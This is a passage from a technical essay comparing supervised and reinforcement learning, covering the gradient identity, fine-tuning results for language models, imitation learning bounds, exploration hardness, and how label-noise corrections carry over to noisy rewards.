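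The No Free Lunch argument also changes slightly when there are three or more labels. Its mirror environment exchanges rewards of 0 and 1. With two labels, this gives another classification task with the classes swapped. With three or more, it rewards every label except the true one, which isn't a classification task with one right answer per photograph. The argument then needs the $K$ rotated worlds instead of a single mirror world.

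Because the agent's answers don't affect which photograph comes next, it sees each one about once in $N$ rounds. If it memorizes all 50 wrong labels, it loses 50/1,000 = 0.05 of reward per round on the training set, and it can't increase that loss by seeking out the photographs with wrong labels. By contrast, in the easy environments where Everitt and colleagues' two agents fail, the agent can always stay where it is, so it can collect the same false reward for ever.

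The construction leaves out generalisation. A classifier also has to do well on photographs outside the training set. In CRMDP terms, these photographs are extra states in which the agent must act without having observed their rewards.

### What a reward leaves out

Barto and Dietterich describe the same conversion for any loss function, but add that it isn't clear why anyone would want to do this, because it makes the problem more difficult. They don't say why it does at that point, but the loss of information is enough to explain it, since bandit feedback replaces full-information feedback.

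With two labels, the learner can always infer the correct label from the reward. If "cat" earns no reward, the answer must be "dog". With more labels, the learner has to search. If it sees the same photograph repeatedly and tries a different label each time, it needs $(K+1)/2$ attempts on average to earn its first reward, where $K$ is the number of labels. That is two attempts with three labels and about 5,000 with 10,000 labels.

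Even so, the converted task is easy by the standards of reinforcement learning. Barto and Dietterich point out that an option is usually best only relative to the others, so a learner can't recognise the best option without trying worse ones. A mobile phone user who finds three bars of signal doesn't know whether there are four bars round the corner. In the converted task, an agent that knows the rules can stop at the first reward of 1, because no answer can earn more. But if the oracle is fallible, the agent may stop at the wrong label.

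The learner loses this information only if it has to work from rewards alone. If it has the labelled training set, it can calculate the reward for every possible answer. Whether it is then doing reinforcement learning depends on how broadly we define the term.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses the term "reinforcement learning" very broadly in *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, an essay on the website Arbital. He requires little more than that the algorithm receive its objective as numerical rewards. The environment is whatever process computes the rewards and observations, such as a human reviewer or a board game. Even forming an internal representation counts as an action. Supervised learning qualifies because the data and the loss function define a reward.

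Christiano distinguishes supervised learning from the rest of this broad category because the information the algorithm receives does not depend on its behaviour. The algorithm therefore doesn't need to explore, and it can reuse its data. With labels, it can score any new classifier on every old photograph, which it often can't do with rewards alone because a wrong guess among three or more labels leaves the true one unknown.

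By this criterion, classification with bandit feedback is outside supervised learning because the reward depends on the program's answer, even though the next photograph doesn't. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) draws a similar boundary for language models, treating ordinary supervised training as the special case in which every positive reward is 1 and the data distribution is fixed independently of the model.

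### The gradient identity

Supervised and reinforcement learning also update a model in related ways. Modern classifiers and language models have parameters $\theta$ that determine the probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ of each answer $y$ to an input $x$. Training changes these parameters in small steps, each in a direction given by a gradient, written $\nabla$.

Supervised learning usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the recorded label. Gradient descent reduces this loss by moving the parameters along $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)$.

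In reinforcement learning, the goal is to increase the expected reward, $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the gradient of this sum is

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; r(x,y)\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is the policy gradient. An agent can estimate it by sampling answers from its own policy and weighting each one by its reward.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, turn the supervised gradient into this form by multiplying and dividing by $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$:

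$$\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\; \frac{\mathbb{1}[y = y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\; \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Every term on the right is zero except the one for $y^*$, where the two probabilities cancel. Cross-entropy training therefore follows a policy gradient in which the labeled answer earns a reward of 1 divided by the model's probability of that answer, and any other answer earns 0. If the label is "fox" and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the model would sample "fox" one time in ten and receive a reward of 10 each time, so the average weight on "fox" is 1.

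The identity shows that the two methods update the model in the same direction, but not that they have the same objective. The "reward" changes as the model learns, but the derivation treats it as a constant when taking the gradient. If we let the reward vary with the model, its expected value is $\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) \times 1/\pi_\theta(y^* \mid x) = 1$ for every model, which leaves nothing to maximise.

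Sampling would also be a wasteful way to train on labelled data. *GFT* (2026) calls supervised training a degenerate case of reinforcement learning, with an extremely sparse reward and high variance, because only an exact match with the demonstration receives a reward. In the fox example, nine samples in ten would teach the model nothing. A supervised learner has the label, so it computes the whole sum at once instead of sampling.

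Removing the division by the probability leaves an ordinary reward of 1 for a correct answer. This changes how strongly the model learns from each example. For example, in a model that computes a score for every label and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula, cross-entropy pushes the correct label's score up in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is that label's probability, while the plain reward pushes it up in proportion to $p(1-p)$.

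| Model's probability of the correct label | Push from cross-entropy | Push from a plain reward of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Wu and colleagues argue that dividing by a small probability makes the gradient excessively large and training unstable. The table suggests a milder effect. The push from cross-entropy never exceeds 1, because the gradient of $p$ shrinks as fast as $1/p$ grows. The difference is that cross-entropy pushes hardest on answers to which the model gives low probability, while the plain reward barely pushes on them. Such a small push may help when these answers are labelling mistakes, and some noise-tolerant losses rely on it, but it will hurt when they are facts the model has yet to learn.

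### Testing the idea on language models

A language model generates its answers in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers token by token, normally with cross-entropy loss. Dynamic fine-tuning, a method by Wu and colleagues, changes one line of this procedure. It multiplies the loss for each token by the model's current probability of that token, which cancels the division by that probability in the identity.

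They trained models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and averaged the accuracy on five benchmarks. They also tried the method on factual questions from Wikipedia. Zhu, Su and colleagues tested it on medical questions in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025). The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Test | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
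| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |
| Factual questions | 31.2 | 36.6 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 10,000 examples | 31.4 | 33.4 | 29.2 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-2-7B, 100,000 examples | 31.4 | 35.7 | 38.1 |

The gains in mathematics are large, but the model did worse on factual questions and on the smaller medical dataset than it had before any training. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by the model's confidence strengthens its existing predictions. Zhu and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data and the model drifts from its starting point. They added a penalty for moving too far from the original model, and medical accuracy rose to 42.0% with 10,000 examples.

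The gradient identity probably doesn't explain the success in mathematics. Wu and colleagues derive it for complete answers, but when they weighted complete answers by their probability, the smaller Qwen model scored 15.8%, no better than before training. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, a weight so small that the model barely learns. The version that works weights each token separately, and each token continues the demonstrator's text, whereas in reinforcement learning the model continues text it generated itself.

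Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, reach a related conclusion by another route. They start from data that some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ generated and that someone then filtered, keeping only the successes. Let $\tau$ be a complete answer or sequence of actions, with a reward $R(\tau)$ of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. If $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the current policy produces $\tau$, its expected reward is

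$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[R(\tau) \log p_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The inequality follows from applying $x \geq 1 + \log x$ to the ratio of probabilities. The expectation on the right includes only successes, so maximising it is the same as supervised fine-tuning on the filtered data. Fine-tuning therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is tight while the policy is close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and becomes looser as the policy moves away.

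Their example has two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}$, and the right lever always gives a reward of 1. A reference policy that pulls each lever equally often averages $\tfrac{3}{4}$. Two thirds of its successes come from the right lever, so a model that imitates the successes pulls the right lever two thirds of the time and averages $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{5}{6}$. This is better than the reference policy, but the best policy gets 1. The filter discarded the failures, which were evidence that the left lever is worse.

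Qin and Springenberg's remedy gives more weight to examples that are more probable under the current model than under the reference policy. In the lever example, this leads to the best policy. They also used it to fine-tune a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 worked solutions. The model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. The competition has 30 questions, so the difference is three answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the model scored 64.1%, against 60.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

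*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) compares several explanations for why developers use reinforcement learning on language models even though labels may carry more information than rewards. It finds the most support for one that applies when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In that case, a reward model trained on people's preferences between answers can be fairly simple and easy to learn. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are best under some simple reward model, which takes less data than searching all policies.

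### Can reinforcement learning become supervised learning?

Barto and Dietterich say that reinforcement learning can't in general be reduced to supervised learning. The environment returns a reward and a next state, neither of which specifies the correct action. The states that matter are the ones the best policy would visit, but the learner doesn't receive examples from that distribution because its own actions determine which states it sees.

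Supervised learning also usually aims for a low average error, while reinforcement learning needs an approximation that leads to good actions. If we learn the reward function from examples and then pick the action with the highest predicted reward, a low average error is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good choice. Suppose a phone user goes to the spot with the strongest signal on a coverage map. If the map shows every spot as two bars too weak, the user still finds the best spot, despite the large average error. But if the map is right about 999 spots and greatly overstates the signal at one bad spot, the user goes to the wrong place, even though the average error is tiny.

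Reinforcement learning can be partially converted into supervised learning. In 2005, John Langford and Bianca Zadrozny related a policy's expected reward to the accuracy of classifiers on a series of constructed classification problems. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) summarized another approach in the title of their article, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*. The two-lever example illustrates how this can work. If the model that earns 5/6 acts again and then imitates its own successes, it pulls the right lever four times in five and earns 0.9. Each further round doubles the ratio of right pulls to left, so the reward approaches 1. Every round is ordinary supervised learning, but the data come from the learner's own behaviour and the rewards it received.

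The most widely used conversion, imitation learning, avoids rewards. An expert performs the task, and a supervised learner predicts the expert's action in each state. Barto and Dietterich's example is steering a car. A good driver never puts the right wheels off the road, so the training data contain no examples of how to get back. A learner that is correct in 99.99% of the states a good driver visits will still make a mistake eventually, and it may then leave the road completely.

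We can calculate how much such mistakes cost. Suppose each step on the road earns 1, the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, and after the first error the car earns nothing. An error at step $h$ of a drive with $H$ steps costs the reward for that step and all later ones, which is $H - h + 1$. The expected loss is therefore at most

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \varepsilon\,(H - h + 1) = \varepsilon\, \frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

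With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the learner loses about 0.5 on a drive of 100 steps and about 48 on a drive of 1,000 steps, so the loss grows almost a hundredfold when the drive is ten times as long. In 1,000 separate classification tasks with the same error rate, the expected loss would be 0.1.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) credits the analysis of this growth with the square of the horizon to Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, who showed in 2010 that it can occur in an MDP with only three states. One remedy, an algorithm called DAgger, lets the learner act and asks the expert what to do in the states the learner reaches. Its loss grows only in proportion to $H$ if an expert who takes over after a single bad action can always recover with little extra loss. But the training data depend on the learner's behaviour, so the method lacks the property that Christiano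 regards as characteristic of supervised learning.

Foster and colleagues show that imitation from a fixed set of demonstrations can do better than expected from the older analysis, which bounds the error rate per step and then assumes that each error can ruin the rest of the drive. Foster and colleagues train with cross-entropy, which they call the logarithmic loss, and bound how far the learner departs from the expert over a complete drive. If the learner makes no mistakes on 99 drives in 100, it loses at most 1% of the largest possible total reward, however long the drives are.

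With $n$ demonstrations, a finite set $\Pi$ of candidate policies and total rewards between 0 and $R$, they prove that the loss is at most of order

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}.$$

The horizon doesn't appear in this formula. If every step can earn up to 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows in proportion to $H$, not $H^2$. The result requires that the expert always takes the same action in the same state, that $\Pi$ contains the expert's policy, and that the learner uses one set of parameters for all steps. If it learns a separate policy for each step, the loss grows in proportion to $H^2$ again. This can also happen if the expert acts at random. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not increase with the horizon after the researchers put the rewards on a common scale.

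Both analyses assume that the expert's actions are the right ones to copy. The learner receives no rewards, so it can't discover that the expert was wrong. By contrast, TD-Gammon, a backgammon program trained by reinforcement learning, found ways of playing certain positions that human experts later adopted.

### Exploration is computationally harder than prediction

A learner with no expert to imitate has to explore. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) prove in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that, under an assumption from cryptography, exploring can take more computing time than prediction. This difficulty remains even if all the rewards are correct.

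They study block MDPs, in which the agent sees a complex observation, such as a camera image, but the transitions and rewards depend only on a small number of hidden states. For example, many different images may show the kitchen. Each observation belongs to exactly one hidden state, and the learner doesn't know the rule that connects them. The prediction task is regression, in which the learner receives observations with numerical labels that depend on the hidden state and has to predict the labels of new observations. The exploration task is to find a set of policies that together reach every hidden state about as reliably as possible.

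The assumption concerns learning parities with noise, a problem in which a learner must find a secret string of bits. Each example consists of a random string and an extra bit, which records whether the number of positions where the random string and the secret both have a 1 is odd or even. The extra bit is wrong with probability $1/2 - \delta$. Without errors, one can find the secret by solving linear equations. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to find it grows faster than any power of $1/\delta$ as $\delta$ approaches zero and the extra bit becomes close to a coin toss.

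A simplified version of their construction shows why exploration is harder. Each observation contains a clue to a hidden bit, disguised by a noisy parity that is correct with probability $1/2 + \delta$. In regression, the learner can combine the clue with a label that matches the hidden bit with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, which gives it a parity example that is correct with probability $1/2 + 2\delta\varepsilon$. An explorer has no label, so it can only compare two observations from the same episode, each with its own noise. The resulting example is correct with probability $1/2 + 2\delta^2$. If $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the two probabilities are 50.2% and 50.02%. Under the assumption, the second problem takes far more computing time.

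The full theorem is about longer episodes. For any constant $C$, there is a family of block MDPs in which exploration takes longer than regression by a factor of at least

$$(H A S \log |\Phi|)^C,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $A$ the number of actions, $S$ the number of hidden states and $\Phi$ the set of candidate rules for recognising them. The comparison applies to regression data that could have come from a policy in one of these MDPs, and it places a limit on how many samples the algorithms use. The gap can be any power of the problem's size, but the theorem doesn't make it exponential.

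A second theorem does give an exponential bound, and it covers agents that seek reward. It relies on a strong form of the assumption that pseudorandom permutations exist. These are keyed ways of shuffling data that no efficient algorithm can tell from a random shuffle. Under this assumption, Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs in which an agent needs exponential time even with a ready-made regression solver, unless the solver is exponentially accurate. The agent can't use the solver because it has no efficient way to produce informative labels for its observations.

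The same paper lists three cases in which regression is enough. The first is learning from a fixed dataset that covers all the relevant states. The second is an environment with deterministic transitions, where the agent can explore by trying fixed sequences of actions. The third is a task with only one step per episode, where acting at random explores well enough and reinforcement learning is computationally equivalent to regression. Classification with rewards in place of labels is an example of the third case, because the learner's answer doesn't affect the next input.

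## Which results about noisy labels carry over to noisy rewards?

Most results about random label noise carry over to rewards, as long as the chance of an error depends only on the true reward. The learner can then ignore the noise or correct for it. The exceptions arise when episodes vary in length, when rewards have more than two levels, and when some states or actions are noisier than others.

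### Random flips of labels

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, introduced the standard model of random label noise. Each example has one of two labels, which flips with probability $\eta$, independently of everything else. They require $\eta$ to be below 1/2, which excludes labels that are random and labels that are wrong more often than right. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching every traveller for a while. A search may miss a smuggler's contraband, or find contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's bag.

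A rule with true error rate $d$ disagrees with the noisy label if the rule is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round. The probability of a disagreement is therefore

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,d.$$

A rule's expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels rises with its true error rate $d$, so with enough data the rule that disagrees least with the noisy labels is also the most accurate. If 20% of labels flip, a perfect rule disagrees with 20% of them and a rule with a 10% error rate disagrees with 26%. The noise narrows the gap between the two rules from 10 percentage points to 6.

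A narrower gap takes more examples to detect. With $N$ candidate rules, Angluin and Laird's argument shows that

$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples are enough to get an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. Suppose the official has 1,000 candidate rules and wants to be 98% sure of an error rate of at most 20%. Without noise, 55 travellers are enough. The formula gives about 1,600 travellers if 20% of the labels flip, and about 14,400 if 40% do. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also take an impractical amount of computing time, although Angluin and Laird give an efficient method for one important class of rules.

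Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, allow the two labels to have different flip rates. Let $\rho_+$ be the probability that a positive label turns negative and $\rho_-$ the probability of the reverse, with $\rho_+ + \rho_- < 1$. If a prediction has a loss of $\ell_+$ when the label is positive and $\ell_-$ when it is negative, they replace these losses with

$$\tilde\ell_+ = \frac{(1-\rho_-)\,\ell_+ - \rho_+\,\ell_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}, \qquad \tilde\ell_- = \frac{(1-\rho_+)\,\ell_- - \rho_-\,\ell_+}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-}.$$

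The new loss, averaged over the noise, equals the true loss. With enough examples, a learner can therefore minimise the new loss on noisy data and get the same result as from clean data.

### Random errors in rewards

For rewards, suppose that the true reward is 0 or 1. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, the probability of observing 1 when the true reward is 0. Let $b$ be the false-negative rate, the probability of observing 0 when the true reward is 1. The average observed reward is then $a$ for a true reward of 0 and $1-b$ for a true reward of 1. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, combine the two cases in one formula. If $\dot r$ is the true reward and $\hat r$ the observed one,

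$$\mathbb{E}[\hat r \mid \dot r] = a + (1-a-b)\,\dot r.$$

The factor $1-a-b$ is Youden's index, $J$. Because the formula is linear, it also holds for averages, so a policy with an average true reward of $V$ has an average observed reward of $a + JV$. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, policies that truly earn 0.8 and 0.5 per step appear to earn 0.66 and 0.45. As long as $a + b$ is below 1, the better policy still has the higher average observed reward. If $a + b = 1$, all policies have the same average observed reward, and if $a + b$ exceeds 1, the ranking is reversed.

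If $a = b = \eta$, the factor is $1 - 2\eta$, as in Angluin and Laird's formula. But unequal error rates are harmless here, while unequal flip rates can mislead a classifier. Take the annotator who labels 20% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats, and a blurry picture that is a cat with probability 0.55. The annotator will label it "cat" with probability $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.55 = 0.485$, so a classifier that matches the labels as often as possible will answer "dog". Natarajan and colleagues show that such noise moves the threshold for answering "cat" from a probability of 1/2 to

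$$\frac{1/2 - \rho_-}{1-\rho_+-\rho_-} = \frac{0.4}{0.7} \approx 0.57.$$

The reward error rates now depend on the action. The answer "cat" has a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, and the rates are swapped for "dog". The formula for rewards relies on the rates being the same for every action. Natarajan and colleagues correct for the noise by weighting the mistakes. In this example, the penalty is 0.55 for contradicting a "cat" label and 0.45 for contradicting a "dog" label, which moves the threshold back to 1/2.

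### The surrogate reward

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, adapted Natarajan and colleagues' corrected loss to rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, their surrogate reward is

$$r_{\text{sur}} = \frac{\hat r - a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, an observed 1 becomes $0.9/0.7 = 1.286$ and an observed 0 becomes $-0.1/0.7 = -0.143$. Both averages come out right:

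- If the true reward is 1, the agent observes 1 with probability 0.8, so the average is $0.8 \times 1.286 - 0.2 \times 0.143 = 1$.
- If the true reward is 0, the agent observes 1 with probability 0.1, so the average is $0.1 \times 1.286 - 0.9 \times 0.143 = 0$.

The correction increases the variance, because dividing by $J$ multiplies the variance of the observed reward by $1/J^2$. The last column of the table gives the number of readings needed to estimate a true reward of 1 with a standard error of 0.1.

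| $a$ | $b$ | $J$ | Observed 1 becomes | Observed 0 becomes | Variance if the true reward is 1 | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.286 | −0.143 | 0.33 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.75 | −0.75 | 1.31 | 132 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 6 | 600 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 5.5 | −4.5 | 24.75 | 2,475 |

Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards still converges to the best policy. Their upper bound on the number of samples grows by a factor of $1/J^2$, which is about 2 in the first row of the table and 100 in the last. Similarly, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that if the reward noise has a mean of zero, as it does after the correction, the standard estimate of the policy gradient stays correct on average but varies more.

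Sumyk and Kosovan tested the correction on agents that operate desktop software. A vision-language model judged from the final screenshot whether the agent had completed the task. The researchers estimated the model's error rates for each operating system on a separate set of tasks with known outcomes. Averaged over three benchmarks, training on corrected rewards gave a success rate 12.6 percentage points higher than no fine-tuning and 5.1 points higher than training on the uncorrected judgements.

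It's not obvious why the correction helped. Each attempt earned a single reward at the end, and shifting and rescaling that reward can't change which policy is best, apart from a small effect of discounting. The correction may have helped the training process by making the updates larger and giving failed attempts a reward slightly below 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a similar model of binary errors to language models that learn from noisy verifiers.

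### Expected reward as a noise-tolerant loss

Some loss functions tolerate noise without any correction. One of them is the expected 0/1 reward in disguise. Suppose that a model gives each label $i$ a probability $u_i$ and answers by sampling from these probabilities. If the recorded label $y$ earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, the expected reward is $u_y$. The mean absolute error (MAE) compares the model's probabilities with a target of 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the rest:

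$$(1-u_y) + \sum_{i \neq y} u_i = 2 - 2u_y.$$

Minimising MAE is therefore the same as maximising expected reward.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that MAE tolerates symmetric label noise, which replaces the true label with probability $\eta$ and picks each of the other $K-1$ labels equally often. Their proof applies to any loss whose values for all $K$ possible labels add up to a constant $C$, whatever the model predicts. For MAE, $C = 2K - 2$. If $L$ is the loss on the true label, the losses on the wrong labels add up to $C - L$, so the average loss under noise is

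$$(1-\eta)L + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(C-L) = \frac{\eta C}{K-1} + \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)L.$$

As long as $\eta$ is below $(K-1)/K$, the model with the lowest true loss also has the lowest expected loss on the noisy labels. With ten labels, the method can in principle tolerate any error rate below 90%. For rewards, the true answer goes unrewarded with probability $b = \eta$, and any given wrong answer is rewarded with probability $a = \eta/(K-1)$, so the formula gives the same factor, $1 - a - b = 1 - \eta K/(K-1)$.

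Cross-entropy lacks this property, because the sum of $-\log u_i$ over all labels depends on the prediction and can be arbitrarily large. Suppose 40% of fox pictures have the right label and the rest are spread evenly over nine other labels. MAE is lowest when the model gives "fox" a probability of 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when it gives "fox" 0.4 and every other label 0.067. "Fox" still has the highest probability, so a model that matched these probabilities exactly would classify correctly. But with a finite training set, cross-entropy gives the most weight to examples whose labels have low probability under the model, and many of those labels are wrong.

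Ghosh and colleagues compared the two losses on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and news articles (RCV1). They corrupted only the training labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy on clean test data.

| Data and loss | No wrong labels | 30% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4 | 91.4 | 58.9 |
| MNIST, MAE | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1 | 56.0 | 30.8 |
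| CIFAR-10, MAE | 78.1 | 70.1 | 53.3 |
| RCV1, cross-entropy | 91.3 | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| RCV1, MAE | 87.3 | 86.9 | 86.4 |

The drawback of MAE is slow training because, like the plain 0/1 reward, it produces only a small gradient when the model considers the correct label unlikely. This may explain its lower accuracy on the clean news articles. According to *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026), the difficulty of training with MAE has led to extensive research on losses that are both tolerant and easier to optimise. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives a general method for modifying other losses to meet Ghosh and colleagues' condition. A reinforcement learner with 0/1 rewards is already noise-tolerant, but it also learns slowly at first.

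### More than two reward levels

With several possible rewards, Wang and colleagues describe the noise by a confusion matrix $\mathbf{C}$, whose entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability of observing reward level $k$ when the true level is $j$. For example, a robot might earn 0 for leaving a room dirty, 0.5 for a fair job and 1 for a thorough one, and its sensor might make these errors:

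| True reward | Observes 0 | Observes 0.5 | Observes 1 | Average observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The most common reading is correct in every row, but a robot that always does a fair job appears to earn more than one that always does a thorough job. With two reward levels, noise can't reverse a ranking if the correct reading is the most common one for each level.

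The ranking of policies can change even if the average observed rewards stay in the right order. Suppose the sensor always reads 0 and 1 correctly but reads a fair job, whose true reward is 0.5, as 0 in 40% of cases, so that its average observed reward is 0.3. A robot that always does a fair job earns 0.5 but appears to earn 0.3. Another robot does a thorough job 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, so it earns 0.4 and appears to earn 0.4. The ranking is guaranteed to stay the same for all policies only if the average observed reward is a positive multiple of the true reward plus a constant. This always holds with two reward levels and $a + b$ below 1.

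The surrogate reward repairs the ranking if $\mathbf{C}$ is invertible. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the list of true reward levels and $\mathbf{s}$ the list of surrogates for the observed levels. The surrogates must satisfy $\mathbf{C}\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{R}$, so $\mathbf{s} = \mathbf{C}^{-1}\mathbf{R}$. For the sensor in the table, an observed 0 stays at 0, an observed 0.5 becomes −0.278 and an observed 1 becomes 1.667. The negative value offsets the 1.667 that a fair job gets in 40% of cases, since $0.6 \times (-0.278) + 0.4 \times 1.667 = 0.5$.

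If the matrix is unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate it during training:

1. Record the observed rewards for each pair of state and action.
2. Take the most common reading for each pair as its true reward.
3. For each estimated true reward, calculate how often each reading occurred. These shares form the matrix.
4. Invert the matrix, train on the surrogate rewards and update the estimate as more readings arrive.

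This works only if the true reward for a given state and action is always the same. A slot machine that pays out 70% of the time looks just like one that always pays but has a counter that misses 30% of the payouts.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Atari video games with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. Exact images rarely recur, so they treated neighbouring frames as the same state when estimating the matrix. These are the average scores with an error rate of 30%:

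| Game | Observed rewards | Surrogate, known matrix | Surrogate, estimated matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 538 | 1,669 | 1,543 |
| Carnival | 920 | 4,220 | 4,094 |
| Ms Pacman | 1,110 | 1,470 | 1,591 |
| Phoenix | 2,600 | 4,172 | 2,589 |
| Seaquest | 409 | 728 | 262 |

The correction helped in all five games when the matrix was known. With an estimated matrix, it made almost no difference in Phoenix and lowered the score in Seaquest, but raised the overall average by about 80%.

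### A learned model of the noise

Wang and colleagues' method needs a limited number of reward levels and repeated visits to the same states. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, replace the table of readings with a neural network called a distributional reward critic. The critic divides the range of rewards into intervals and uses the state, the action and the next state to predict how likely the observed reward is to fall into each. The method then moves each observed reward into the most likely interval. With intervals 0.1 wide, for example, an observed reward of 0.93 becomes 0.23 if the most likely interval is 0.2 to 0.3.

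This extends majority voting to similar states, so the agent doesn't need to visit each state many times. It also works for continuous rewards, such as a robot's speed. The basic version must be given the range of rewards and the number of intervals in which the noise operates. A more general version estimates both. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and looks for the number at which their prediction loss stops rising.

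Chen and colleagues tested both versions in 48 settings, combining four simulated robots, three interval counts and four noise levels. Each version scored best or within 5% of the best in 44 settings. The best existing method did so in 11 settings in one comparison and 12 in the other. On two of the robots, Wang and colleagues' surrogate rewards did worse than uncorrected rewards, even though the method had the true confusion matrix. One likely reason is that the surrogate depends only on the reading, whereas the critic also uses the state and action.

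The critic still relies on the correct interval being the most common one. The tests met this condition even at the highest noise level, which moved 70% of the rewards to other intervals at random. With six intervals, the correct one received 30% of the rewards and each of the others about 14%.

### Episodes of different lengths

The constant $a$ in the formula for rewards is harmless only if every policy collects it equally often. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 0 or 1 at every step. If an episode has $T$ steps and a true total of $G$, the observed total is on average

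$$aT + (1-a-b)\,G.$$

The first term is a bonus for longer episodes. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, a robot that finishes in 10 steps with a true total of 5 has an average observed total of 4.5, while one that takes 100 steps with a true total of 1 averages 10.7. The surrogate reward removes the bonus by subtracting $a$ at every step, and the average totals return to 5 and 1.

The constant can also be a penalty. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a cart and earns +1 for every step, up to 200 steps. Wang and colleagues randomly changed some of these rewards to −1. If this happens with probability $e$, the average observed reward per step is $1 - 2e$. For $e$ above 1/2 this is negative, and the agent maximizes its observed reward by dropping the pole at once. At the highest error rate in their table, a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network, scored 17 when trained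 on the observed rewards and 186 when trained on surrogate rewards based on the known error rates.

Only tasks where the agent's behavior can change the length of an episode have this problem. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, episodes with the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d end early if the robot falls over, while episodes with HalfCheetah and Reacher always continue to the step limit. In ordinary classification, the number of predictions doesn't depend on the classifier, so adding a constant to every loss never changes which classifier is best.

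### What deep networks tolerate

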